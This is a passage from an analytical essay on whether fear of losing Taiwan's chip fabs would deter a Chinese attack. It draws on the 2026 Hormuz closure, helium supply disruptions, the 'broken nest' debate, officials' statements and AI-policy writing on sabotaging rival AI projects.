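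Iran's main losses came from the American response. In April the United States imposed a naval blockade, which grew into an embargo on Iranian-linked goods across the Indian Ocean (Labh 2026, *The maritime chokepoints that could be worse than Hormuz*). In the rule's terms, Iran kept L low by closing the strait selectively, but then faced a large R. A selective quarantine of Taiwan would carry the same risk for Beijing, because Washington might respond by stopping Chinese trade.

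The blockade must have hurt Iran, whose oil exports pay for much of its government, but it did not make Iran reopen the strait for long. Economic pressure may have helped bring the two sides to an agreement in June, when the Iranian and American presidents signed a memorandum that allowed safe passage for 60 days. Tensions then rose again, the United States restored the blockade in July, and in November Iran said the strait would stay closed until Washington met its conditions.

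The United States and Israel also accepted an economic risk when they attacked, since Iran's threat to close the strait was well known. Iran chose to carry out that threat, so the resulting economic loss counts as retaliation, and the threat's failure to prevent the war is a failure of deterrence by punishment.

The disruption has lasted much longer than some leaders expected. On March 9 President Donald Trump said the war would end "very soon", according to Fortune. In early December ship-tracking services still counted only about seven commercial ships a day in the strait, compared with about 85 before the war, though they miss ships that switch off their transponders to avoid attack. Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026) cites American naval data showing 32 escorted crossings a day in late November, against a 2025 average of 138 for all vessels. The highest estimate,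 from a British monitoring agency, still put traffic about 65 percent below normal.

Brent crude, the main international oil benchmark, rose above $100 a barrel in July, according to Axios' *It's one choke point after another in the global economy*. By then, Iran-allied Houthi forces were threatening the Red Sea, which Saudi Arabia had been using to bypass the Strait of Hormuz. By late November the price had fallen to $92.57, but an American official said insurance for a single Hormuz crossing had reached $64 million, according to International Business Times Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Latest*. The International Maritime Organization had counted 25 seafarer deaths.

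These losses fell very unevenly. Gulf states could not export much of their oil and gas, and Asian countries had to compete for what was left. In the United States, the world's largest oil and gas producer, drivers paid more for fuel but producers earned more. Japanese manufacturers and Qatari gas workers had no say in the US decision to attack.

Iran was already at war, and its leaders had reason to fear for their own survival, so S, the rule's term for the value of holding back, was very low. Closing the strait was one of the few ways Iran could hurt a much stronger enemy. Its leaders now threaten a larger shock. Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, told CNN that a new American attack would bring the worst economic crisis of the century, according to International Business Times Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying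 Drone*.

The closure is strong evidence against the idea that governments will not risk a shock to the world economy. It is weaker evidence against self-deterrence, because most of the shock fell on other countries. Iran's selective closure also gives self-deterrence some support, because the prospect of losing its own exports seems to have influenced how Iran closed the strait, though it did not prevent the closure.

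### Helium, gas and chip production

The war also tested how well chipmakers cope with losing helium, a vital supply. They use it to cool chips during manufacturing, and no affordable substitute exists. A physicist quoted in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) said that neon could replace it but might cost 10,000 times as much.

Qatar produces about a third of the world's helium, as a by-product of natural gas at its Ras Laffan plant. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz trapped that supply in the Gulf. In March Iran also struck Ras Laffan, and Qatar expects repairs to the whole facility to take at least three years, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*. Customers were already receiving almost no helium from Qatar, so the strike made little immediate difference to them, but it means reopening the strait will not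 quickly restore the supply. If China destroyed Taiwan's fabs during a blockade, customers would likewise feel the effect mainly after the blockade ended.

Taiwan depended on Qatar more than any other major buyer did. It bought nearly 88 percent of its imported rare gases there in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026).

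Chipmakers found other suppliers. Using customs data, Wang (2026) found in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* that by July the United States had become the three economies' main source of helium and other noble gases. American helium exports rose by 70 percent. Restrictions by other governments made it harder to find suppliers. China temporarily banned some exports of these gases, and Russia imposed temporary controls on helium in April to protect its own supply, according to La Nación's *US designates helium as a critical material, citing its importance for semiconductors*.

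The shortage raised costs. CBS News cites a former executive at the gas supplier Air Liquide as saying that spot prices, or prices for immediate delivery, had tripled. The American chipmaker Polar Semiconductor reported that one of its three suppliers was rationing helium. But SK Hynix, a large South Korean memory chip maker, said there was "almost no chance" of an effect on its production because it had enough stock and several suppliers. In November, Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company shutting a plant.

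Taiwan relies heavily on gas for power and regularly bought liquefied natural gas from Qatar, so the loss of Gulf supplies threatened the fabs' electricity as well as their helium, while fuel prices were rising worldwide.

Sales figures show no sign of a large fall in chip production. The world's foundries had record revenue in the second quarter of 2026, the first full quarter after the closure. TSMC's third-quarter revenue was about 50% higher than its quarterly average for 2025. Revenue can rise while production falls if prices go up or a company makes more of its expensive chips, so production could have fallen slightly. But these figures make a severe shortage of helium or power at TSMC unlikely.

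Chipmakers may still run short of helium. Some suppliers are drawing on reserves stored in underground caverns, and the United States sold its federal reserve in 2024. CBS News warns that American producers cannot replace Qatar's helium indefinitely.

Taiwan's experience with helium is useful for testing forecasts of a chip shortage. Taiwan relied on one country for 88 percent of its helium, a vital material, but kept its factories running because helium from Wyoming works as well as helium from Qatar. Chips are much less interchangeable. *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, points out that a company that changes its chip supplier also has to alter its software and have the product certified again.

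### Intel's plant in Israel

Iran's war with Israel put at risk a more advanced chip plant than Kremniy El, Intel's Fab 28 at Kiryat Gat. Fab 28 makes chips with the Intel 7 process, which is several generations behind the leading edge but far ahead of anything in Russia. The IRGC had also named Intel as a target.

Whether the war damaged or stopped Fab 28 remains uncertain. TrendForce's *Israel Reportedly Withdraws $425M Intel Grant as Kiryat Gat Expansion Remains Uncertain* (July 2026) describes the fab as in production and mentions no damage. But the article is about subsidies and could easily have left out a short stoppage, so it is not good evidence that the plant escaped attack, still less that Iran chose to spare it. Intel's situation is also not evidence about Israel's other chip plants.

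The site's commercial problems began before the 2026 war. Intel had paused a $25 billion expansion at Kiryat Gat, and in 2025 it cut around 200 jobs at Fab 28. Israel then withdrew a $425 million grant for that year, though a smaller one for 2026 was still in the budget in July. Meanwhile, Intel announced a €5 billion investment in its Irish fab. Earlier fighting in the region may have influenced these decisions, but so may Intel's wider financial difficulties, so the decisions don't clearly show how war affects investment in fabs.

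Even a confirmed Iranian strike on Fab 28 would be a weak test of self-deterrence, because sanctions already made it hard for Iran to buy Intel's processors. Intel's customers around the world would lose some of their processor supply. The strike would still show how foreign buyers and governments respond when a war takes a commercial fab out of production, which Ukraine's attacks on Kremniy El could not show.

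### Comparison with Taiwan

None of these attackers was in China's position. The table compares their attacks with a Chinese strike on Taiwan's fabs in a war that Beijing had started.

| | Kremniy El | Amazon's Gulf data centres | Strait of Hormuz | Taiwan's fabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Ukraine | Iran | Iran | China |
| Attacker's dependence on the target | None | Almost none | High, but it tried to exempt its own ships | High for consumer electronics, lower for AI |
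| Who started the war | Russia | United States and Israel | United States and Israel | China |
| Attacker's stakes | National survival | Survival of the regime | Survival of the regime | Unification |
| Alternatives for users | Other Russian chips and smuggled imports | Data centres elsewhere | Pipelines and escorted ships, for part of the oil | Few until new fabs open |

The most important difference between these attacks and a Chinese attack on Taiwan's fabs is the attacker's dependence on the target. Ukraine and Iran struck sites whose products they did not use, and when Iran closed a route it did use, it tried to keep its own trade going. China could not be as selective if it destroyed a fab in Taiwan, because the same plants make chips for Xiaomi's phones and Nvidia's AI servers.

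The wars in Ukraine and Iran are better evidence of what China might do after a war began than of whether it would start one. Ukraine and Iran were already under attack when they struck chip and computing sites, so they had already suffered much of the harm that retaliation might have brought. A Chinese government considering an invasion would still have its trade, foreign reserves and peace to lose. It could also wait, which Ukraine could not do once Russian troops had crossed the border.

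The governments that started these wars faced a choice more like that earlier decision. Russia invaded despite its energy trade with Europe, and the United States and Israel attacked despite the danger to Gulf oil. Both cases reduce confidence that economic losses alone will prevent war. But neither attacker needed its enemy's products as badly as Chinese phone makers need Taiwanese chips.

The United States could also hope that Iran would not dare to close the Strait of Hormuz, or that the US Navy would reopen it quickly. But if the fighting itself stopped Taiwan's fabs, Beijing could not avoid a chip shortage by frightening Taiwan or its allies.

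Neither the Ukrainian nor the Iranian government treated chip or computing sites as off limits. President Volodymyr Zelensky publicly congratulated his forces on hitting Kremniy El, and Iranian media published lists of technology companies as targets. RUSI expects other countries to follow Iran's example. RUSI also reports that the United States and Israel had themselves carried out physical and cyber attacks on Iran's digital infrastructure.

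Both attackers nevertheless argued that their targets served the enemy's armed forces. The laws of war protect civilian sites but allow attacks on military ones. A site with both uses can be a lawful target if, among other conditions, the expected civilian harm is not excessive compared with the military gain. Kremniy El, which sold almost all its output to the Defence Ministry, had a weak claim to protection. Amazon's data centres had a stronger one, since they supported banks and delivery apps and Iran probably did not know whether they did any military work.

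TSMC's fabs would fall between these cases. Their customers are overwhelmingly civilian, but they also make chips for American weapons and for the AI systems that armed forces increasingly use. A government that wanted to attack them could use much the same argument as Iran. Chatham House reports that some analysts think American attacks on Venezuela and Iran, and the limited protests that followed, may have reduced the damage that using force against Taiwan would do to China's reputation.

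A weaker norm matters most for a government with little else to deter it, such as one that has already lost access to the chips.

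## Official statements and proposals to destroy Taiwan's fabs

In November 2021 two American scholars proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own fabs if China invaded. Officials in Washington, Taipei and Beijing joined the debate that followed. Their statements are among the few public clues to what governments believe about the chip shock, although every speaker had some reason to exaggerate or deny its deterrent effect.

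### The broken nest proposal

McKinney and Harris (2021) published the idea of destroying Taiwan's fabs in *Broken Nest*, an article in the US Army War College's journal. The title comes from a Chinese proverb that no egg can stay whole beneath a broken nest. The article was the college's most downloaded paper that year, according to Datacenter Dynamics.

McKinney and Harris doubted that the United States could still deter an invasion by military means. They thought China could probably overrun Taiwan even if American forces intervened. A Chinese analyst with contacts in the navy told them that China aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. Washington's threat to fight was also losing credibility, because a war between nuclear powers would be ruinous even for the winner. People in Taiwan were moving away from a Chinese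 identity, so Beijing had less hope of peaceful unification. This reduced S, the earlier rule's term for the value of not attacking.

"Broken Nest: Deterring China from Invading Taiwan" proposes making Taiwan not worth having. The idea comes from a 1975 conversation in which Mao Zedong told Henry Kissinger that he would not want Taiwan back yet because it was full of counter-revolutionaries and so "not wantable".

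McKinney and Harris proposed the threat to TSMC as one part of a package, and wrote that no single part would be enough. Taiwan would also buy weapons suited to resisting an invasion, prepare its people for a long struggle against occupation, and threaten chip plants on the mainland. The United States would lead a ban on chip exports to China and might let Japan, South Korea and Australia develop nuclear weapons. Washington would also assure Beijing that it did not support Taiwanese independence, so that China would find peace tolerable.

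The plan relied on China's need for foreign chips. McKinney and Harris cited a report that only 6 percent of the semiconductors used in China in 2020 were made there. Without TSMC, they expected China's high-tech industries to be "immobilized" in the middle of a war and the economic damage to last for years. The Communist Party could then hardly meet its development goals for 2035 and 2049, which help it justify its rule. "Immobilized" is probably too strong, since in Bloomberg's war scenario China keeps the output of its own plants and Chinese factories face a 30 percent shortfall.

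Beijing also had to believe the threat, so McKinney and Harris suggested a mechanism that would carry it out automatically once an invasion was certain. They wanted Taiwan's leaders to announce the policy in advance, which would make it embarrassing to back down. They also wanted the United States and its allies to offer refuge to Taiwanese chip engineers. They cited Sweden as a precedent because it threatened during the Second World War to wreck the iron mines that supplied Germany. Germany never invaded, but Sweden kept selling it ore until late in the war, so the threat may not have been the reason.

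### Turning a side effect of war into a threat

In the second version of the silicon shield, China loses Taiwan's chips because war stops the fabs as a side effect. Under the broken nest proposal, Taiwan would ensure that loss and announce it beforehand. This is deterrence by punishment, so the added loss belongs in R, the retaliation an attacker expects. McKinney later said the proposal was partly inspired by *The Three-Body Problem*, a Chinese science-fiction series in which humans deter alien invaders by threatening to doom both civilisations.

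The earlier invented example shows how believable such a threat has to be. An attacker who expected two years without chips was ahead by 25 units after losses and retaliation, and it attacked because S was only 15. Destroying the fabs would add four more years without chips, or 40 units.

| Chance, in the attacker's view, that Taiwan carries out the threat | Expected extra loss | What remains of the 25 units | Decision when S is 15 |
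|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 21 | Attacks |
| 25% | 10 | 15 | Turning point |
| 50% | 20 | 5 | Holds back |
| 100% | 40 | −15 | Holds back |

A threat that Beijing only half believed could therefore be enough to deter an attack. But the threat would change only some attackers' decisions. An attacker that expected the war alone to leave it without chips for five years would already hold back, while one whose expected gain, B, was 200 units instead of 70 would attack even if it were certain to lose the fabs. Most objections to the proposal amount to saying that China is one of these two kinds of attacker.

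### Eric Chan's reply

Eric Chan, a strategist for the US Air Force, replied in the same journal. McKinney, Harris and Chan (2022) then debated the proposal in an Army War College podcast, also called *Broken Nest*.

Chan said the plan would suit the Communist Party of a generation earlier, but that Xi had shown he would accept serious economic losses for political ends when he cracked down on Hong Kong, technology companies and private education. Chan also expected the Chinese public to bear a good deal of hardship for unification. The crackdowns are weaker evidence than they appear, because none of them hurt China's economy nearly as much as a year without Taiwan's chips would. Xi could also ease a crackdown if it did too much economic damage, an option he would not have after the fabs were destroyed.

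Chan also argued that Beijing had already taken the loss of chips into account. He said fighting would probably wreck the fabs even if nobody targeted them, and that shortages of food and fuel would frighten the party much more. Harris replied that certain destruction would deter more than a risk of accidental damage. That is right in principle, but the difference may be small. If Beijing already saw a three-in-four chance that the fighting would destroy the fabs, a fully credible threat to destroy them would add only 10 units to its expected loss of 50.

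This objection does not count against self-deterrence. Chan told McKinney and Harris that high economic costs were one reason China had not invaded. He doubted only that Taiwan could add much to those costs.

Chan and McKinney also disagreed about how many chips China made for itself. Chan said that China made much of its own supply. McKinney answered that China accounted for a third of world demand and that Chinese suppliers met only 10 percent of China's demand. Foreign companies also had plants in China, but these relied on imported parts. Chinese production has grown since 2022, so the gap is probably smaller now.

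Harris cited a New York Times report that American intelligence officials believed Xi was worried about his access to Taiwanese chips. This was the most direct evidence in the debate about Xi's thinking, but it is ambiguous because a leader with that worry might avoid a war, build more fabs at home or be tempted to seize Taiwan's.

Chan proposed instead that the United States threaten to destroy much of China's navy and missile force and to cut off its food and fuel. Harris objected that this meant threatening a third world war. Chan agreed that the war would be on that scale but said he did not have a massive nuclear strike in mind.

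### Are the chips a small part of the loss?

Cliff (2022), a specialist on China's armed forces at the Army War College, assessed both sides in a second episode of the *Broken Nest* podcast. He agreed with Chan that losing the chips would matter little compared with the other damage from a war. China's exports to the United States and Japan alone were worth more than $600 billion a year, nearly 5 percent of its economy by his figures. A war would probably end that trade.

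Later modelling suggests the chips matter more. Bloomberg's blockade scenario implies that a year without them would cost China about 4.5 to 8.9 percent of its GDP. Cliff's point still holds for factories that would lose their foreign customers anyway, but it is weaker for the years after a war, when trade might resume but the fabs would still be gone.

Cliff's other objection is harder to answer. He thought the value of formal unification was almost entirely symbolic, since China already trades with Taiwan, invests there and sends visitors. Outsiders can't calculate how much economic damage a leader would accept for a symbol. Party leaders might accept almost any amount if they thought they were about to lose Taiwan for good, since rivals could then push them aside. This suggests that the chip shock deters China more while its leaders believe unification remains possible, which is also why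 McKinney and Harris wanted to reassure Beijing. Cliff thought the proposal had some merit, since anything that makes an attack more harmful to the attacker helps to deter it, but he preferred to rely on defeating an invasion.

### The case that the threat is unnecessary

In May 2023 the Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* rejected the idea outright. It argued that chips hardly affect China's decision, and that there would be no need to destroy captured fabs because they would stop running once American companies withdrew their support.

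Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, argued for destroying Taiwan's fabs in a war and compared this to Britain's sinking of the French fleet in 1940. Soon afterwards, in March 2023, China's foreign minister, Qin Gang, publicly asked why Washington was secretly preparing a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan". When Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, later gave O'Brien an award, China's foreign ministry accused her party of selling Taiwan out. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that people in Taiwan might be less willing to fight for the island if they thought their main backer planned to ruin it. This is plausible, but the Council offered no survey evidence for it.

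In December 2024, McKinney responded to these arguments. He agreed that Beijing had wanted Taiwan long before the island had a chip industry, but argued that China had held back for 75 years because the expected harm from an invasion outweighed the benefits, and that chips had become part of that calculation. A Chinese columnist, Chen Feng, had called Taiwan's chip industry a possible "springboard" for China's economy, so at least some influential people in China saw the fabs as worth capturing. However, Chen Feng and the economist who had called for seizing TSMC are only two commentators, and neither makes decisions about war.

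McKinney also did not want to rely on foreign suppliers to keep captured fabs idle. He expected Chinese engineers to eventually find good enough solutions, as they had with an older generation of lithography machines. If Chinese leaders expect the same, they may see a long-term gain in capturing the fabs, and a credible threat to destroy the fabs would remove that gain. But the gain might be small compared with the value Beijing places on unification.

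### Would Taiwan do it?

Taiwan would have to carry out the threat to destroy its fabs after the threat had failed to deter an invasion. Chinese troops would already be landing, and destroying the fabs would not make them withdraw. It would deprive the survivors of their most important industry and of something to bargain with. Beijing can foresee this and may conclude that Taiwan would not destroy the fabs. A mechanism that destroyed them automatically would reduce that doubt but might go off by mistake, and any politician who proposed one would have to defend it to voters.

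Taiwanese officials have rejected the idea of destroying the fabs. In October 2022 the head of Taiwan's security service said there was no need to destroy TSMC, because China could not run the company's fabs without foreign parts. In 2023 the defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said Taiwan would not tolerate an American attempt to destroy them. These statements make a threat to destroy the fabs less credible, but officials could hardly have said otherwise in public even if they did plan to carry it out.

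The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* objects that losing TSMC would weaken Taiwan's defence because Taiwan needs advanced chips to build missiles. It recommends an embargo on chip sales to China instead. However, missiles can use much older chips, as Kremniy El's products show, and a war might end before new wafers became finished weapons. The threat of an embargo would be more credible than a threat to destroy the fabs, because the governments imposing it would lose much less than Taiwan would lose by destroying them. But Beijing might count on those governments to lift the embargo later.

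Michèle Flournoy, a former American defence official, objected in 2023 that destroying TSMC would cost the world economy about $2 trillion in the first year. McKinney replied that an invasion would already have caused enormous damage. He took her to imply that the United States would keep buying advanced chips from an occupied Taiwan. Sparing the fabs would save the United States little if it then refused to buy from them.

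By late 2024 McKinney thought that Taiwanese officials and ASML had begun to signal a version of the threat themselves. He considered it more credible because foreigners were involved, but judged that it would strengthen deterrence only marginally and that the effect would be hard to measure. He also criticised American export controls, because each chip that China learns to do without in peacetime weakens the threat.

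### Colby and the possibility of an American strike

McKinney and Harris wanted Taiwan's leaders to decide whether to destroy the fabs, but some Americans thought the decision should not be left to them. In 2023 Seth Moulton, a member of the House of Representatives, raised the idea of blowing up TSMC if China invaded, while admitting that the Taiwanese did not like it. Hioe reported in *Bad Taiwan Takes* that Elbridge Colby, a former Pentagon official, approved of the idea. Colby also wrote that year that the matter was "not just a Taiwanese decision" because TSMC was too important to everyone else.

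In a February 2024 post, Elbridge Colby called disabling or destroying TSMC "table stakes" if China was taking over Taiwan, and asked whether Americans would be "so insane" as to let it fall into Chinese hands intact. Tom's Hardware's *Trump nominee favors ‘destroying TSMC’ fabs if China invades Taiwan* (2024) cited the post that December, when Donald Trump chose Colby to be under secretary of defense for policy, the Pentagon's senior policy job.

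Colby had changed his wording by his confirmation hearing in March 2025. He said that Taiwan's fall "would be a disaster for American interests" and that Taiwan should raise its defence spending towards 10 percent of GDP, the Taipei Times reported. The Senate confirmed him in April. Hioe (2025) described alarm and anger in Taiwan at Colby's earlier remarks, and pointed out that bombing the fabs would be an act of war.

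His posts are evidence about whether a government would strike fabs during a war, not whether it would start one. They contradict the claim that every government would rule out destroying the fabs because of the harm to itself. The United States depends on TSMC more than any other country does, yet someone who later helped run its defence policy regarded destroying the fabs as an obvious step. However, he was out of office when he wrote this and risked little by posting it, whereas a president making the decision would hear from Apple, Nvidia and the Treasury.

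McKinney complained that Chinese propagandists had misrepresented his proposal as an American plot to blow up TSMC, usually without mentioning that it applied only after a Chinese invasion. His complaint was fair as far as his own article was concerned, but O'Brien and Colby had both argued for American action, so people in Taiwan had reasons to worry apart from Chinese propaganda.

Trump took a different view of the fabs' effect on China in a July 2024 interview with Bloomberg, before he returned to office. He said that China would hesitate to bombard Taiwan because "they don't want to lose all those chip plants", McKinney recounts. This is close to a pure self-deterrence argument, but it concerns how China would fight, because a government that wanted the plants for itself might still invade and take care not to hit them.

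The policies Washington has announced since then focus more on moving chip production than on denying it to China. The White House's late 2025 National Security Strategy listed chips as one reason Taiwan matters, but put more weight on the island's location, and called for deterring a war, ideally through military superiority. In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan announced a trade deal under which Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in American chipmaking and related technology, according to Domino Theory's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence*.

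Konrad Young, a former research director at TSMC, fears that these investments could make an American strike more likely. In 2026 he told interviewers that, in an extreme case, Washington might respond to a Chinese invasion by destroying TSMC's plants in Taiwan and relying on those in Arizona, according to the Taiwanese news site NOWnews. Such a strike is unlikely while the Arizona plants still depend on Taiwan for packaging and research, but it would harm the United States less as that dependence shrank.

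### Bessent's warnings

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has given the strongest warning of any senior official about the possible shock. At Davos in January 2026, he called Taiwan's dominance of high-end chips "the single biggest threat to the world economy" and said that a blockade of the island or the destruction of its plants would be an "economic apocalypse", according to Anews' *Taiwan chip dominance biggest threat to world economy* (2026). He repeated the warning on CBS in November, calling the concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan a strategic vulnerability.

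Bessent put Taiwan's share at 97 percent both times. In September 2025 he had said 99 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Treasury Secretary calls Taiwan 'world's biggest single point of failure'*, which remarked that he seemed to forget about Intel. Bloomberg estimates Taiwan's share of all leading-edge logic capacity at 62 percent. Bessent may have meant a narrower group of chips, such as AI processors, but 97 percent is not a sound measure of the whole industry.

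Bessent used the Davos speech to promote moving chip production to the United States. SETN's *美財長再點名台灣！直言97%高階晶片在台是弱點 喊話產能回流美國* (2026) reports that the administration hopes to move a large share of it before Trump's term ends. A frightening forecast helps him justify tariffs and pressure TSMC. His warnings also concern the first condition for self-deterrence, that the shock would be large, but not how much of it would fall on China. They might even encourage an attacker who wanted to hurt the United States, since they publicize how badly it would suffer.

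American officials' actions suggest that they do not trust self-deterrence to protect the fabs. In July 2023 the heads of the CIA and the US intelligence community told the chief executives of Apple, Nvidia and AMD in a classified briefing that China might move against Taiwan by 2027, according to Newsmax's summary of a New York Times investigation. Washington has since pushed companies to buy chips made in America despite their higher price. Jobs and votes are part of the motive, but the government would have less reason to accept the expense if it were confident that no one would attack the fabs.

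### What Taiwanese leaders say

Taiwan's leaders have used the shield mainly to argue for foreign support. Tsai Ing-wen wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021 that the chip industry was a "silicon shield" that helped Taiwan protect itself and others from authoritarian governments. Harris said in the 2022 debate that Taiwan's political and business leaders seemed to treat the industry as a way to draw other countries into its defence. Relying on foreign support in this way follows Addison's original theory, in which China fears American intervention.

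Taiwanese officials have since put more stress on reliability. President Lai Ching-te told a trade show in September 2026 that Taiwan had kept its promises to supply the world and would work with other countries to spread risk, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s chip prowess is built on democracy and rule of law* (2026). A threat to destroy the fabs would be hard to reconcile with that message, because it would give buyers another reason to look for suppliers elsewhere.

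In November Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, wrote that Taiwan was "indispensable" to American ambitions in AI. The US State Department responded by praising Taiwan and TSMC's growing investment in Arizona, according to Voice of America's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026). Lin was arguing for protecting Taiwan, but the investment the department welcomed will make Taiwan less indispensable. Later that month the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, replied to Bessent that the strength of Taiwanese industry was "absolutely not a risk".

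Young, who no longer speaks for TSMC, was more skeptical. He thought the shield had some basis but doubted that other countries would go to war only for chips. He said TSMC disliked the term because it is a company and does not want to be everyone's shield, since a shield is usually the first thing an enemy hits. TSMC also has customers to reassure, so its dislike of the term is weak evidence of whether the shield works.

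### War games, expert surveys and polls

The results of the best-known public war game weigh against McKinney and Harris's military pessimism. *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), a CSIS report by Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham, describes 24 runs of a simulated Chinese invasion in 2026, played with different assumptions. In most rounds American, Japanese and Taiwanese forces defeated the invasion, though they lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. If Chinese planners expect a similar result, they already have a strong reason not to invade, and Taiwan has less need to threaten to destroy its own chip industry.

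The game cannot show whether chips would prevent a war, because it began after China had decided to invade. Players also do not have to live with a ruined economy afterwards.

CSIS also surveyed 52 American and 35 Taiwanese specialists with a Taiwanese defence institute and published the results in January 2024. Most of them thought China could quarantine or blockade Taiwan, but only a minority thought it could invade successfully. This supports the concern that Beijing might choose a form of coercion short of invasion. If it did, either military weakness or fear of losing chips could explain the choice.

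Chan pointed out that opinion polls in Taiwan repeatedly show a large majority in favour of keeping the island's current ambiguous status. He concluded that Taiwan was not moving towards independence, so restraint was not becoming a worse option for Beijing. McKinney and Harris looked at national identity, which can change while support for the status quo stays high. Chinese leaders might care about either. Neither kind of poll tests the claim that threatening TSMC would damage morale; that would require questions about TSMC itself.

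### What Beijing says

In December 2021, China's Taiwan Affairs Office, the government body that handles relations with the island, published a full-page rebuttal of the broken nest proposal on its website. Beijing said it had sought unification long before TSMC mattered, so the company's fate would not affect its decision. McKinney notes that the rebuttal relied on quotations from the *China Times*, a Taiwanese newspaper whose owner has large business interests on the mainland.

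This denial is weak evidence, because Beijing would have issued it whether or not it was true. If Chinese leaders did fear losing the chips, admitting it would show Taiwan and the United States how to deter them. The admission would also suggest to the Chinese public that economic losses could outweigh national unity.

The same office has repeatedly objected to TSMC's expansion abroad. In December 2024 a spokeswoman said Taiwan's ruling party was using the company as a "pledge of allegiance" to the United States, according to Global Times' *Mainland spokesperson warns of harm to Taiwan's industries* (2024). Xinhua's *Mainland spokesperson calls for cross-Strait joint efforts to resist external challenges* (2025) reports that in October 2025 she accused the party of "sacrificing" the island's industries and called for cooperation on AI across the strait. By January 2026, according to a translation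 by the Taiwan Security Monitor, the office was saying that Lai would even destroy the roots of Taiwan's industry to win foreign backing for independence.

These complaints suggest that Beijing cares where the fabs are, although it says they have no bearing on unification. It may want the fabs to stay within reach, or the United States to stay dependent on an island close to China. But the complaints also appeal to Taiwanese voters who worry about losing the industry. In November 2026, Global Times quoted people in Taiwan saying that America was hollowing out the island.

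China's spending on its own fabs is more informative than its statements, because a government would not pay for so many expensive fabs unless it took the loss of foreign chips seriously. But most of that spending would make sense as a response to American export controls even if Beijing had no intention of attacking Taiwan, so it does not show how much weight Chinese leaders would give a cut-off in a decision about war.

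## Strategic analyses of attacks meant to slow a rival's AI

The broken nest debate is about a war in which China tries to take Taiwan. Other writers, mostly AI policy specialists, ask what a government might do if it feared that a rival was about to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. They usually consider attacks on data centres, but their reasoning matters for fabs too, because a government with that fear might accept economic losses that would otherwise stop it from attacking.

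### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set out MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a rival with a superintelligence might develop weapons that overcame even a nuclear deterrent, or might lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone. A threatened state would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded. It would probably start covertly, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and, as a last resort, wider hostilities. A government that expected this would have little reason to bid for dominance.

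The clearest trigger for an attack is what *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves and each generation designs a better one. The paper argues that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

The earlier rule shows why such a fear might outweigh an economic shock. In an invented example, a state that attacks loses 85 units: 60 from six years without chips and 25 from retaliation. The state rates domination by its rival at −200 and sees a 50% chance of it if it does nothing, so S, the value of not attacking, is −100. If an attack would remove the danger completely, the state should attack, because −85 is better than −100. But if an attack would only reduce the chance of domination to 30%, the remaining danger adds −60, for a total of −145, and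 the state should hold back. Attacking makes sense only if it cuts the chance to below 7.5%. Fear of superintelligence can therefore overcome self-deterrence, but only if the government expects an attack to remove almost all of the danger.

It is uncertain whether any government is that afraid. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Citing *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash, they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with another nuclear power over an apparently harmless activity. But they recall that Washington risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were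 visibly improving itself. As of October 2026, they did not think China was determined to race to superintelligence.

### Where fabs appear in this literature

Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* reviews the debate and lists the actions China might take against American AI in order of severity, from cyberattacks to nuclear strikes. The list includes attacks on data centres and electricity grids but not on fabs. One reader replied that an attack on Taiwan or ASML, meant to cut off American supplies, might make Chinese leaders more willing to strike the United States directly.

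Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, count the destruction of data centres or AI chip supply chains among the most extreme forms of sabotage. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI development. Hendrycks and Khoja mention chips only in passing, saying that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware "for months or years". A state could do that with a blockade or export controls, without attacking a fab.

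Other authors want governments to control fabs by agreement. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists inspections, production limits and shutdowns that other countries could verify. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends keeping chipmaking concentrated, because governments can monitor a few plants more easily than many. These plans depend on the fabs surviving. If an attack destroyed Taiwan's fabs, companies would probably spread the replacements across several countries, making them harder to monitor.

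*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) is the article that comes closest to analyzing a strike on fabs. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue, much as Thompson had, that export controls have weakened China's reason to protect Taiwan's chip industry. They add that if Beijing believed the United States was about to gain an unbeatable lead in AI, it might move against Taiwan to cut off America's chip supply. They think Beijing's opportunity is shrinking, because an attack would do less to slow American AI once TSMC's Arizona plants could operate independently, which they considered unlikely before 2030.

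Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect politics to remain Beijing's main concern, and treat AI as an additional reason for a war over unification. They also list reasons for China to wait, including a weak economy, doubts about its armed forces, and the possibility that its leaders think the excitement about human-level AI is overblown.

### Future chips and existing chips

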